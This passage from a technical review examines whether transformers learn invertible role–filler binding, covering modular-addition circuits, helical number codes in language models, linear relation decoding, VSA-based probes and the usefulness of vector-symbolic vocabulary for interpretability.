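| How the network stores pairs | Overlap between roles | Map from subject to object |
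|---|---|---|
| added tags | 1 | no change |
| position stored as size | 1 | rescaling only |
| separate slots with a shared code | 0 while there is room | works on new nouns |
| convolution, elementwise product or random matrices | about k/n | works on new nouns |
| lookup table with random vectors | about k/n | fails on new nouns |

If nouns vary in 76 dimensions and the vector has 4,000 numbers, k/n is 0.02, and convolution would look almost exactly like separate slots. The experiment should therefore start with narrow networks, such as the 64-number bottleneck transformer. If the letters in a two-letter list vary in 25 dimensions, separate slots would still fit and give an overlap near 0, while convolution would give about 0.39. Repeating the measurement with increasingly large vocabularies would show whether the overlap grows steadily, as it should for convolution, or stays near 0 until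 the slots no longer fit. Getting an equally clear result from a language model would require thousands of nouns.

If the overlap were high, lists with three or more positions could narrow the choice further. One could fit a map from the first position to the second and another from the first to the third, then test whether the order of applying them matters. It makes no difference for convolution or elementwise multiplication, but it generally does for matrix binding. Telling convolution from elementwise multiplication is harder, because a Fourier transform turns one into the other and W can include a Fourier transform. The remaining clue is the maps' eigenvalues, the factors by which a map stretches its special directions. They would all be 1 or −1 for MAP with ±1 entries, and mostly complex numbers for HRR.

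## Whether models learn an operation that can be undone

People who call a binding scheme "invertible" can mean any of three things:

1. An outside observer can read the filler from the bound vector with a linear map.
2. An algebraic inverse exists. For each role r there is a map U_r such that U_r(bind(f, r)) = f for every filler f, including fillers nobody has tried yet.
3. The network itself applies the inverse, and it can bind the result again.

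An observer can decode a representation even when no general inverse exists, as with a lookup table of arbitrary vectors. An observer can also miss information that the network itself decodes, as when the GRU's decoder reproduced lists that a linear probe couldn't recover.

| Scheme | Linear readout | Inverse for every filler | Network applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding tags | yes, at the filler's own token | yes, subtract the tag | no, it matches tags |
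| Pointers | yes, at the filler's own token | not needed | no, it copies the filler |
| Rotary embedding | yes, if the position is known | yes, turn back | only within the attention score |
| Sentence vectors | usually | approximately, for fitted roles | not shown |
| Linear attention | yes | yes, while keys are linearly independent | yes, in the version that corrects old entries |

Linear attention best fits the idea of an operation that can be undone, but its designers built the inverse into the architecture. The closest to a learned inverse so far is in the small recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues, which seem to subtract each item from the stored sum after outputting it. The clearest case of a learned product is in arithmetic.

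### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, where counting starts again at 0 after 112. They trained their main network on 30 per cent of the possible pairs. It memorised these first, and got nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

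By then it represented each number n by the sine and cosine of wn at five frequencies w, all multiples of 2π/113. A cosine and a sine together make one complex number, e^(iwn), so each n has five phasors. Adding two numbers multiplies their phasors:

e^(iwa) · e^(iwb) = e^(iw(a+b))

The real part of this equation is the cosine addition formula, cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). The operation is the same as binding in the phasor form of HRR, and multiplying the result by e^(−iwa) undoes it exactly.

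Modulo 5, we can represent each number as an angle, with 72° for each step of 1. To add 3 and 4, we add 216° and 288°, which gives 504°, or 144° after we remove a full turn. That is the angle for 2, the right answer. To undo the addition, we subtract 216° from 144° and get −72°, or 288°, which is the angle for 4.

The network chooses its answer by giving each candidate c a score of cos(w(a+b−c)), added up over the frequencies. For 3 + 4 modulo 5 there are two useful frequencies:

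| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| steps of 72° | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| steps of 144° | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

At one frequency, some wrong answers score fairly well. The two together leave all the wrong answers equally far behind.

In this last step, which Nanda and colleagues describe as rotating by −c, the network compares the sum with every candidate answer c and picks the best match, as a clean-up memory does. The rotation resembles unbinding, but c is not one of the inputs, and the network doesn't recover b from a + b and a.

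They also tested whether the network relies on the products. Replacing the output of each of 433 of its 512 feed-forward neurons with a polynomial containing products of sines and cosines at a single frequency didn't change the network's accuracy. Keeping only the parts of those polynomials that match cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) reduced its prediction error by 77 per cent. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the error.

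### Getting a product by adding

Later work has revised the account of how the network obtains the product. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the method above the Clock, and argued that networks with constant attention weights use another, the Pizza. These networks first average the two phasors:

(e^(iwa) + e^(iwb))/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · e^(iw(a+b)/2)

The average points at half the angle of the sum, so the network still has to double it. For 3 and 4 modulo 5, the average lies at 252°, and doubling gives 504°, or 144°. For 0 and 2, the average lies at 72°, on the opposite side of the circle, and doubling also gives 144°, so both pairs get the answer 2.

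Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how the feed-forward layer does the doubling. Each neuron shifts the angle by its own amount φ, sets negative values to zero, and writes to the output with a shift of 2φ. The sum of many neurons' outputs approximates an integral proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)), the required score. In their main network, the output shift was almost exactly twice the input shift.

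The Pizza gives the right angle, but the length varies with the factor cos(w(a−b)/2). On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, so they average to zero. So do 2 and 8, although their sum is different, so no inverse can recover the inputs from zero. The network compensates by using several frequencies, since two numbers that lie far apart on one circle can lie close together on another. A Pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in its number vectors, and 91.4 per cent when they kept three.

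Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock doesn't occur naturally. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs and re-examined the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. With both learned and constant attention, the typical first-layer neuron receives a sine wave in a plus a sine wave in b, not their product. They say that *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) had already found such sums in the first layer and products in later layers.

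This is consistent with the products that Nanda and colleagues found, because they measured the neurons' outputs and the later work measured their inputs. Any nonlinear function of a sum can create products. Squaring x + y, for example, gives 2xy as well as x² and y². So these networks compute something close to a phasor product by adding first and then applying a nonlinear function to the sum.

### Why numbers are a special case

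The networks have learned an algebra over numbers, which is a smaller achievement than binding roles to arbitrary fillers. In a VSA, red∗square should differ from every other pair. In addition modulo 5, however, 3 + 4, 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 must all give the same vector because they have the same answer, so the vector can't identify which numbers were combined. One can still recover 4 from the result by supplying 3, but supplying 1 would return 1.

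Training can also place the numbers at equal steps round a circle, because the task itself gives them that order, and the same few circles work for every input. Colours and shapes have no such order, so to bind them by multiplying phasors, a network would have to handle vectors whose angles at different frequencies are unrelated.

An adding network might be able to do this without having been trained to. Most of its neurons each work at a single frequency, so it may combine the angles at each frequency separately. A researcher could test this by replacing a number's vector with one that has five random angles, which would correspond to no number, and checking whether the network still adds the angles. If it does, it has learned something close to general phasor binding; otherwise, its product works only for the 113 numbers it was trained on.

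An adding network can also subtract indirectly. For example, adding 2 undoes adding 3 modulo 5, because 3 + 2 equals 0 modulo 5. But someone would have to feed the first answer back in as a new input. A one-layer network outputs scores for the possible numbers, and it can't use that output as an input to a second sum in the same pass.

The same algebra covers multiplication. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that transformers trained to multiply modulo a prime use discrete logarithms to turn the problem into addition. Modulo 5, every number except 0 is a power of 2: 1 = 2⁰, 2 = 2¹, 4 = 2² and 3 = 2³. To multiply 3 by 4, add their exponents, 3 and 2, to get 5, which wraps round to 1 because the powers repeat every four steps. The answer is 2¹ = 2, which matches 12 modulo 5. Earlier researchers had found a dense and confusing mixture of frequencies in these networks. The paper attributes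 this to their arranging the numbers in numerical order instead of by exponent, which means that an orderly product can look arbitrary when it is analyzed in the wrong coordinates.

### Number codes in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found similar circles in three pretrained language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They describe the vector for a number *a* as a linear function of *a* itself and the sine and cosine of 2π*a*/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, so they call this a helical code. The terms with T = 2 distinguish odd numbers from even ones, and those with T = 10 encode the last digit.

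To test the code by patching, they gave GPT-J an addition problem, replaced the vector for its first number with the helix code for another number, and measured how much the score of the new answer rose. The helix code raised it by 7.21, and the other number's actual vector raised it by 8.34. For the subtraction a − 23, the increases were 7.05 and 7.45. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. GPT-J therefore uses the same number code for addition and subtraction, but this doesn't show that it subtracts by turning the helix's circles backwards.

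In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, attention heads bring the helices for a and b to the last token, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. However, they couldn't isolate the step that multiplies sines and cosines. Other researchers doubt that there is a single method. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a competing view that attributes models' correct answers to a "bag of heuristics".

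Periodic codes are weak evidence by themselves. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found the periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of every model they examined, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, on the same text, then tested whether a linear probe could identify a number's last digit from each network's vectors. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfection 100, the probe scored 85 for the transformer but did no better than guessing for the LSTM, even though the LSTM had the stronger signal at period 10. Larger differences between numbers with the same last digit obscured that signal. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching largely avoids this problem because it tests whether the model uses the code.

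Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, then found the part of Llama-3.1-8B that does much of the adding. They asked it questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama treats August as 8, computes 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It does this even though it arranges the months in a circle, which it could have turned by six steps. When Feucht and colleagues patched the relevant part of the vector from such a question into an ordinary sum, Llama answered with the number they expected, here 14, over 60 per cent of the time. That figure includes an error in which it sometimes answers 114. It never answered with a month.

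Most of layer 18's effect on sums comes from the same 28 neurons, whether the sums involve months, weekdays, hours or plain numbers. Removing these neurons reduced accuracy from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing all the layer's other feed-forward neurons reduced it only to 86 per cent.

These neurons can multiply directly, because each feed-forward neuron in Llama computes two numbers from the token's vector, applies a nonlinear function to one, and multiplies the result by the other. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one factor from the starting point and the other from the number of steps. For example, one neuron's first factor responds to hours that are multiples of five, and its second responds to offsets of one, six, eleven and so on. The neuron's output is large only when both conditions hold, much like one entry of an outer product.

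If the layer had one such neuron for every combination of remainders, and all combinations with the same total wrote to the same place, it would sum the outer product along its wrapped diagonals, which is Plate's circular convolution. Llama uses far fewer neurons, whose outputs combine to point at the correct angle. The finding is still the most direct evidence here that a language model has learned to multiply two changing quantities in its own layers. It also supports Kantamneni and Tegmark's number code and rules out the obvious guess about how Llama uses the circle of months.

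It is unknown whether Llama can run the operation backwards. Feucht and colleagues left out questions such as "Which month is four months before July?", which would be a natural next test. If the same 28 neurons handled these questions, with only the code for the offset reversed, the model would have an inverse that it actually uses.

### Relations as linear maps

Facts about the world offer a different kind of inverse. To complete "Miles Davis plays the", a model has to get from its vector for Miles Davis, s, to a vector o from which it can predict "trumpet". Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximate this whole computation by

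o ≈ βW_r s + b_r

The matrix W_r and the vector b_r depend on the relation, here "plays the instrument", but not on the person. Hernandez and colleagues obtained W_r by measuring how small changes in s change o and averaging the results over eight examples. These measurements tend to underestimate the change in o, and the constant β corrects for this.

This works more like unbinding than matrix binding, although W_r resembles the matrix for a role. By the middle layers, the vector for Miles Davis already contains his instrument, his birthplace and other facts, and W_r extracts the instrument. If s were a sum of attributes bound to roles, the dual vector for "instrument" would also extract it. Unlike a trained probe, W_r approximates what the model's own layers do with s, so where the approximation holds, the model itself performs something close to a linear readout.

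Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, ranging from the instruments people play to the colours of fruit. In 48 per cent of them, a linear map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects, though they checked only the first token of each answer. The map failed for other relations, such as the chief executives of companies, even though the tests included only facts that the model got right. The model must retrieve the facts that the map gets wrong in some nonlinear way.

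To change the model's answer from "trumpet" to "guitar", they took o′ from a guitarist and ran the map backwards:

Δs = W_r⁻¹(o′ − o)

Adding Δs to the vector for Miles Davis should make the model answer "guitar", and Hernandez and colleagues report that such edits can control the output. They used an approximate inverse that ignores the directions that W_r shrinks almost to zero, a compromise similar to those of Plate and of Zhang and McCoy.

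However, no inverse could recover Miles Davis from "trumpet", because many people play the trumpet. The edit works because it starts from the full vector for Miles Davis and changes only the part that affects W_r's output. This resembles swapping one term in a fitted sum of role–filler products. The inverse is also computed by the researchers, and the model can answer the question without one.

A VSA would handle all relations with one operation, changing only the role vector, whereas Hernandez and colleagues fitted a new matrix for each relation. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for structure that these matrices share. It found that many of them compress together into far fewer numbers, and that they reflect properties that recur across relations. Arithmetic again seems to be the favourable case, since models that learned to represent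 a whole collection of relation matrices generalised well on arithmetic relations but only to a limited extent on general language. So the matrices share some structure, but there is not yet a general rule that produces the right matrix for any relation.

### Building the product in

Ordinary transformers may fail to learn a general product either because they can't express one or because training doesn't lead them to it. Smolensky and colleagues ruled out the first reason in 2024 by constructing transformers that process symbols with tensor products. But we can infer little from a hand-built network about what training on text will produce.

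Another approach is to build the multiplication into the architecture and learn the rest through training. In 2019, Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues designed the TP-Transformer, in which each attention head multiplies the vector it retrieves, entry by entry, by a learned role vector. It did better than an ordinary transformer on a large collection of mathematics problems. In 2023, Alam and colleagues built an attention layer that binds keys to values by circular convolution, adds up the results and unbinds the sum with each query. Its main advantage was speed on long inputs.

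Neither result shows that ordinary transformers lack binding. A built-in product may make a solution easier to learn or add useful capacity, while an ordinary transformer may reach a similar solution less directly. Greater speed is even weaker evidence of what the slower model can represent. Settling the question would require looking inside both models, for instance by fitting role–filler products to each and testing the fit on withheld pairs. The difference between the two kinds of model is also less clear now, since models such as Llama already multiply pairs of numbers in their feed-forward layers.

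Ganesan and colleagues show how hard it can be to train a network with a VSA, although they used other kinds of network than transformers. Their networks assign labels to a text, sometimes from a list of hundreds of thousands. Instead of giving every label its own output, they gave each a fixed random vector and had the network output a single HRR vector:

s = p∗X + m∗(A − X)

Here ∗ stands for circular convolution, X is the sum of the vectors for the labels that apply, A is the sum for all labels, and p and m mean "present" and "missing". When they trained the network to match s number by number, it did no better than guessing. They think it was fitting the noise from so many bindings. Training succeeded when they unbound the output and rewarded the network for returning the right labels. The method made the output layer up to 99.55 per cent smaller, often with similar or better accuracy,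 but it did less well with 670,000 labels.

This is a trained network that produces vectors meant for unbinding, but it doesn't have to learn binding itself. Rearranging the formula gives

s = m∗A + (p − m)∗X

Since p, m and A never change, s is a linear function of X. The network only has to add up the right label vectors after a fixed transformation, without multiplying two things that both vary from one text to the next, such as a colour and a shape.

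### Binding a bound result

In a VSA, the designer can bind a colour to its role and then bind the result to an object's label, using the same operation at both levels. A network that learned a fully reversible scheme could do the same and later undo both steps.

No published experiment seems to test this directly in an ordinary trained language model. Lookbacks come close, because one retrieved pointer leads to another, but each step is a lookup, not the inverse of a product. The edits by McCoy and colleagues also come close, because moving "clever" from the subject to the object changes a phrase inside a larger structure. But their formula gives "adjective of the subject" its own role vector, which need not have anything in common with the vectors for "subject" or "adjective of the object". A model could therefore pass the test with a separate, flat role for every place in the sentence.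 That would work for familiar structures, but the list of roles would grow with each level of nesting.

The subject-to-object map from the experiment proposed earlier could distinguish the two possibilities. If the model nests its bindings, it binds a noun to "subject" or "object", and binds an adjective first to "adjective" and then to "subject" or "object". The same change from "subject" to "object" then applies to both words, so a map fitted on nouns should also predict, without refitting, what each adjective contributes when it describes the object. If the model uses separate flat roles instead, there is no reason to expect the map to work on adjectives.

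The test has a practical weakness because fitting a map to nouns doesn't constrain it in directions that nouns don't use. If the model keeps adjectives in a separate part of the vector, the prediction will fail even if the binding is nested. A sensible starting point would therefore be structures that allow the same words at both levels, such as lists of lists of letters, where one can compare "second item of the first list" with "second item of the third" for every letter.

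## Whether the engineered vocabulary helps or misleads

Several papers explicitly describe transformers in VSA terms. A VSA term is useful if it leads to a prediction that plainer words, such as "lookup" or "copy", would not, but misleading if it prompts researchers to look for an operation the network doesn't perform.

### Attention as soft unbinding

In *Attention as Binding*, Dhayalkar (2026) gives the fullest mapping of transformers onto vector symbolic architectures. He treats keys as roles, values as fillers, queries as cues for roles, softmax weighting as soft unbinding, and the residual stream as a superposition of the results. The paper is a conceptual review and reports no experiments, so the mapping rests on the algebra and on other people's findings.

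Treating keys as roles works well enough for list numbers and variable names. But keys also carry the identity of words, and a word can be used to look up one answer and then be the answer to another question. When someone asks who loves tea, "tea" is used for the lookup, but in the next question it may be the answer. A VSA whose product is its own inverse handles both questions the same way. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that transformers use different mechanisms for the two directions, whereas a reader who took "binding" in the VSA sense would have expected a single mechanism.

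Dhayalkar describes the attention weights both as the unbinding step and as "soft binding coefficients". A VSA binds when it stores a pair and unbinds when it reads one, so the query can't affect the binding. Attention weights are computed from the query, so they can only be part of unbinding.

The last step of the mapping has a gap. Dhayalkar writes that each attention output corresponds to one or more bound pairs, which the residual stream adds up. But a head's output is a weighted sum of values and does not include the keys. If one head retrieves red, another retrieves blue, and both write them unchanged, the stream receives red + blue, with no record of which colour belongs to the square. The heads' output matrices could keep the colours apart by writing W_1·red + W_2·blue. This is matrix binding, but the role is determined by the head instead of the key.

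Dhayalkar lists ways in which real attention departs from a VSA: keys overlap, heads do several jobs at once, and attention often spreads over many tokens. The paper also uses the mapping to diagnose errors. For example, it attributes a model's swapping of two variables to poor separation of roles from fillers. However, a pointer mechanism with two similar addresses would make the same mistake.

The measurements Dhayalkar proposes would be more useful. One is to insert known roles and fillers into a model and test how well a probe recovers each filler as the number of pairs grows. If recovery got worse even when the addresses stayed easy to tell apart, that would be evidence of a shared store. Another is to fit convolutions or permutations to what a head does. Dhayalkar leaves both to future work.

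### Near-orthogonal vectors in GPT-2

Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, did run experiments on the weights of GPT-2 small. They use "binding" to mean multiplying a vector by a suitable matrix. In their account, an attention head unbinds with its query, key and value matrices and binds with its output matrix. Dhayalkar uses "unbinding" for the weighted lookup between those steps, so the two papers apply the same word to different parts of the same head. Nearly every layer of a neural network multiplies vectors by matrices, so finding this kind of binding in GPT-2 is unsurprising.

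The claim has some content because it requires the matrix to roughly preserve dot products, so that later layers can still tell its outputs apart. Knittel and colleagues tested this by multiplying various weight matrices by their own transposes and looking for a strong diagonal, which shows that a matrix consists of nearly orthogonal vectors. They found one for the word embeddings, the attention matrices and the output matrices of the feed-forward layers. But a matrix of random numbers would also pass this check, because two random vectors in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude. The network would therefore probably have passed before training.

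The main experiment tested whether a plain sum of other vectors could approximate each feed-forward neuron's input weights. The candidates were word embeddings and, in a second round, the vectors that earlier neurons and attention heads write to the residual stream. A greedy search added candidates as long as they improved the match. In the first layer, the sum had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real weights for more than 80 per cent of neurons. In the middle layers, 30 to 50 per cent of neurons reached a cosine of 0.3.

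A cosine of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of a weight vector's squared length, and 0.3 for 9 per cent. Even these figures need a baseline, which Knittel and colleagues don't give. Suppose the weights were random and the candidates were 50,000 random vectors, about the size of GPT-2's vocabulary. The forty best candidates would have cosines averaging about 0.12 with the weights, and their sum would reach

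40 × 0.12 / √(40 + (40 × 0.12)²) ≈ 0.6

The cosines alone are not good evidence, although the true chance level may be lower because real word vectors aren't random and the search considered only a shortlist for each neuron.

The words the search picked are better evidence. One neuron's list was full of first names such as Chris, Kevin and Jeff, and another's contained "remarked", "commented", "complained" and "said". Chance wouldn't produce lists like these. In one intervention, silencing a neuron made "to" less likely after "In relation" but not after "I was listening". So GPT-2 does seem to add up vectors for related words and respond to the total, which supports superposition. None of the experiments tested binding in the sense of recording which items belong together, and Knittel and colleagues call the findings preliminary.

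### A VSA code as the target of a probe

Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, trained a network to translate a language model's internal state into a VSA code. They gave each of 2,996 concepts a random vector of 4,096 entries, all +1 or −1. For the analogy "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso", the target is

sign(denmark∗krone + mexico∗peso)

The language model reads the analogy without its last word. The researchers take the last token's vectors from the upper half of the layers, sort them into five clusters, add the five cluster averages, and feed the sum to a probe with 55 to 71 million parameters. If the probe's translation works, unbinding mexico from its output and cleaning up the result should give peso.

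Across six models, from GPT-2-medium to the 109-billion-parameter Llama 4 Scout, the probe got an average of 92.7 per cent of the target's entries right. A control with shuffled inputs got 75 per cent, so the probe's score is less impressive than it sounds. The sum of two ±1 entries is zero half the time. If the code records zero as −1, three quarters of all entries are −1, and always guessing −1 would score 75 per cent.

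The retrieval results are stronger. When Bronzini and colleagues changed the wording to "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to", the probe's best match was the missing word 83 per cent of the time, ranging from 69 per cent for GPT-2 to 89 per cent for Llama 3.1. With shuffled inputs, the figure fell to 8 per cent. The language models' own top prediction was the missing word only 35 per cent of the time, though this was partly a formatting problem, since Llama 4 usually predicted a blank space.

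This does not establish that language models contain a VSA, because the researchers supplied the random codes and the multiplication. A probe this large could compute the product itself from a state that holds "Mexico" and "peso" without binding them. It may not even need "peso", because the reworded analogies use the same pairs as the training data. The probe could have learned to output mexico∗peso whenever the state indicates "Mexico" and "currency". The shuffled control shows that the probe depends on the model's state, but it doesn't rule this out.

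A better control would be to retrain the probe with the wrong partners, such as always pairing Mexico with the krone. If it then retrieved "krone" just as reliably, the original accuracy would mostly reflect what the probe had memorized. Withholding some pairs from training would also help. Bronzini and colleagues acknowledge that their one-way translation doesn't allow causal tests. Their two-way version can steer a model from one language to another, but it uses single concepts such as "German", so it doesn't test binding either.

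The VSA code is still a convenient format for a probe's output, whatever the model does internally. An ordinary classifier needs a separate output for every question, while a VSA vector can encode several pairs at once and researchers can decide afterwards what to query.

### Lists of features can miss relations

Wattenberg and Viégas argue for studying how features combine, and their argument holds even if no network uses a VSA. Suppose a network represents an ordered pair of items as x + Ay, where A is a fixed matrix. With 1,000 concepts, a good sparse autoencoder would list 2,000 features, because each concept v also appears as Av when it comes second. They call these duplicates echo features. The list doesn't show that v and Av are the same concept in different positions.

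If the network multiplied the two items instead, each of a million combinations could have its own feature, and most would be too rare for the autoencoder to find. Wattenberg and Viégas call what such methods overlook "dark matter". This may include binding tags, since a tag matters only because it matches another tag, and a researcher looking for features with meanings of their own could easily miss it.

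Echoes could also explain why the best direction for predicting a model's behaviour is sometimes a poor one for changing it. For example, a layer might add information about the previous token, so that token i becomes t_i + A·t_(i−1). If a prompt ends with a toxic word followed by a harmless one, a probe on the last token will detect toxicity along Av. But if the model's next word depends mainly on v, subtracting Av will not make the text much less toxic.

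Describing features in role-filler terms helps with this problem because it predicts that one matrix connects every concept to its echo. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for such matrices in lists of features. Zhang and McCoy have since found something similar in sentence vectors, where they could build probes for both subjects and objects from a single set of filler vectors.

The role–filler formula helps less with finding the features. On ModernBERT, the features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder matched pairs such as "actor as subject" with a quality of 72.5 per cent, compared with 99.8 per cent for an autoencoder built from Zhang and McCoy's formula. An autoencoder trained with labels for the same pairs, but without the formula, reached 99.99 per cent, so the improvement seems to come from knowing which pairs to look for. The formula adds the connection between "actor as subject"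 and "actor as object".

### Where transformers differ from the designed systems

One objection to the vocabulary is that VSA codes are random, while learned codes have meaningful geometry. Knittel and colleagues note that GPT-2's word vectors are nearly orthogonal overall but that related tokens point in similar directions. Lee and colleagues mention a transformer trained on multiplication whose vectors for the ten digits form the corners of a pentagonal prism.

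Binding itself doesn't require random codes, however. Multiplication by a role of ±1 entries, for example, preserves the similarity between fillers:

(red∗square)·(crimson∗square) = red·crimson

The usual estimate of how much a vector can hold fails when the items stored in it are similar. If red and crimson have a cosine of 0.9, a clean-up memory can tell them apart only by the small part that differs. For the same reliability, the width of the vectors must grow in proportion to 1/(1 − cosine), so telling red from crimson takes ten times as many entries as telling apart two unrelated colours. Someone interpreting a transformer can still use the algebra of binding, but shouldn't use capacity figures that assume random vectors.

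A second objection is that a VSA stores everything in one fixed-width vector, while a transformer keeps a vector for every token. This is a good reason not to describe a model's whole memory as a superposition. Dhayalkar calls the growing cache of keys and values a superposed store, but the model appends each new pair to a list rather than summing the pairs. The term still fits single vectors that hold many pairs, such as those at the end of a sentence.

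The objection to "unbinding" is that it suggests an inverse operation, when a model may just select a token and copy from it. Defenders can reply that a VSA also selects, because its clean-up memory picks a single stored item, and that softmax attention is formally an unbinding with infinitely wide roles. Still, the two accounts predict different outputs before a single item is selected. Suppose the square is red and the circle is blue, and an experimenter gradually changes a query from "square" to "circle". Linear unbinding blends the answers in proportion, so a query that is 60 per cent square and 40 per cent circle returns 60 per cent red and 40 per cent blue. In a softmax head where a full match scores 10 and a mismatch 0, the same query produces scores of 6 and 4, and the head returns 88 per cent red. At 70 per cent square, it returns 98 per cent red. Measuring a head's output as the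 query changes would show which description fits better.

### What each term predicts

| Term | Prediction | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Role | a place has the same vector in every text, so edits transfer between texts | Llama's lookbacks use different directions in different story collections |
| Filler | a word contributes the same content in every role | in attention, the answer to one question can be the address in another |
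| Superposition | each added pair makes the others harder to read | a cache of separate tokens is not a sum |
| Binding | exchanging partners changes a vector even if its contents stay the same | Knittel and colleagues use the word for matrix multiplication in general |
| Unbinding | one operation recovers any filler, including new ones | the researcher may perform it when the network doesn't |
| Clean-up | errors favour known items that resemble the right one | a copied item may never have been noisy |

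The term "clean-up" should be used more, because language models have a fairly close counterpart in their output step. Knittel and colleagues describe how GPT-2 compares its final vector with the vector of every word in its vocabulary. Once it has chosen a word, it starts the next step from that word's exact vector, so any noise in the old vector is gone. Viewing this step as clean-up leads to the prediction that a model will chain more lookups reliably if it writes down the intermediate results.

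Models often reason better when they write out their steps, but clean-up is not the only possible explanation. Writing also gives the model more rounds of processing and new tokens to attend to. An experiment could compare written steps with meaningless padding of the same length, which adds processing but doesn't clean up anything. Dhayalkar instead explains the benefit by treating each written step as an addition of role–filler pairs to the model's internal state. This explanation leaves out clean-up, the easiest part of the analogy to test.

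### Whether to call the structure symbolic

McCoy and colleagues describe role–filler sums as "symbolic structure" that emerges in neural networks. They mean that discrete items occupy places in a structure and that one can change either the item or its place independently. Many cognitive scientists use "symbolic" for something stronger. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who understands one sentence can understand others with the same structure and familiar words, because the mind combines symbols according to their form. In their view, a network that could do this would merely be implementing a symbol system.

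*LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (Boleda, 2025) uses yet another definition. It counts a network's behaviour as near-symbolic if a small part of the network, such as a neuron or an attention head, is causally involved in a single linguistic construct. In one example, changing one neuron in a translation model turned its Spanish for "the interested parties" from "las partes interesadas" into "los partidos interesados", switching the article, noun and adjective from feminine to masculine.

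The same finding can count as symbolic under one of these definitions but not the other. The translation neuron is near-symbolic in Boleda's sense, although nobody has shown that it involves roles or fillers. In GPT-OSS, moving a word to a new role worked well only when McCoy and colleagues edited many token vectors at once. That is symbolic structure in their sense, but it isn't located in a small part of the network.

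A reviewer of Boleda's paper objected that symbols appeal to researchers because people can interpret them, whereas people can't interpret what happens inside a language model. Boleda replies that being symbolic is separate from being interpretable, and that language isn't completely symbolic anyway. In "the frightened child", for example, "frightened" can be a form of a verb or an adjective. Boleda also cites a study that found more than one function in about 90 per cent of GPT-2 small's attention heads, and takes the other 10 per cent as a sign that networks specialise even when they don't have to. That inference is weak, since those heads may have other, unnoticed functions.

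The essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* objects to the word for a different reason. It argues that symbol systems are mainly external tools, such as written equations, which people and networks learn to use with effort and internalise only approximately. Its main example is the International Mathematical Olympiad, where Google DeepMind's 2024 system reasoned in the formal language Lean and reached silver-medal level, while its 2025 system reasoned in ordinary language and reached gold. So a system can do good mathematics without taking strictly formal steps. But this comparison doesn't show how the later system's vectors encode structure, and a network could find its proofs by intuition while using role–filler products internally.

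The evidence from McCoy and colleagues fits quite well with the essay's claim that symbolic descriptions are only approximate, though the approximation was good enough for most of their edits to GPT-OSS to work.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's stronger claim is about how a system handles new combinations, and fitting existing vectors can't test that. According to the essay, even adults may systematically extend what they have just learned only 70 to 90 per cent of the time. An experiment on networks would therefore need human scores on the same material before occasional failures could count as evidence against symbolic structure.
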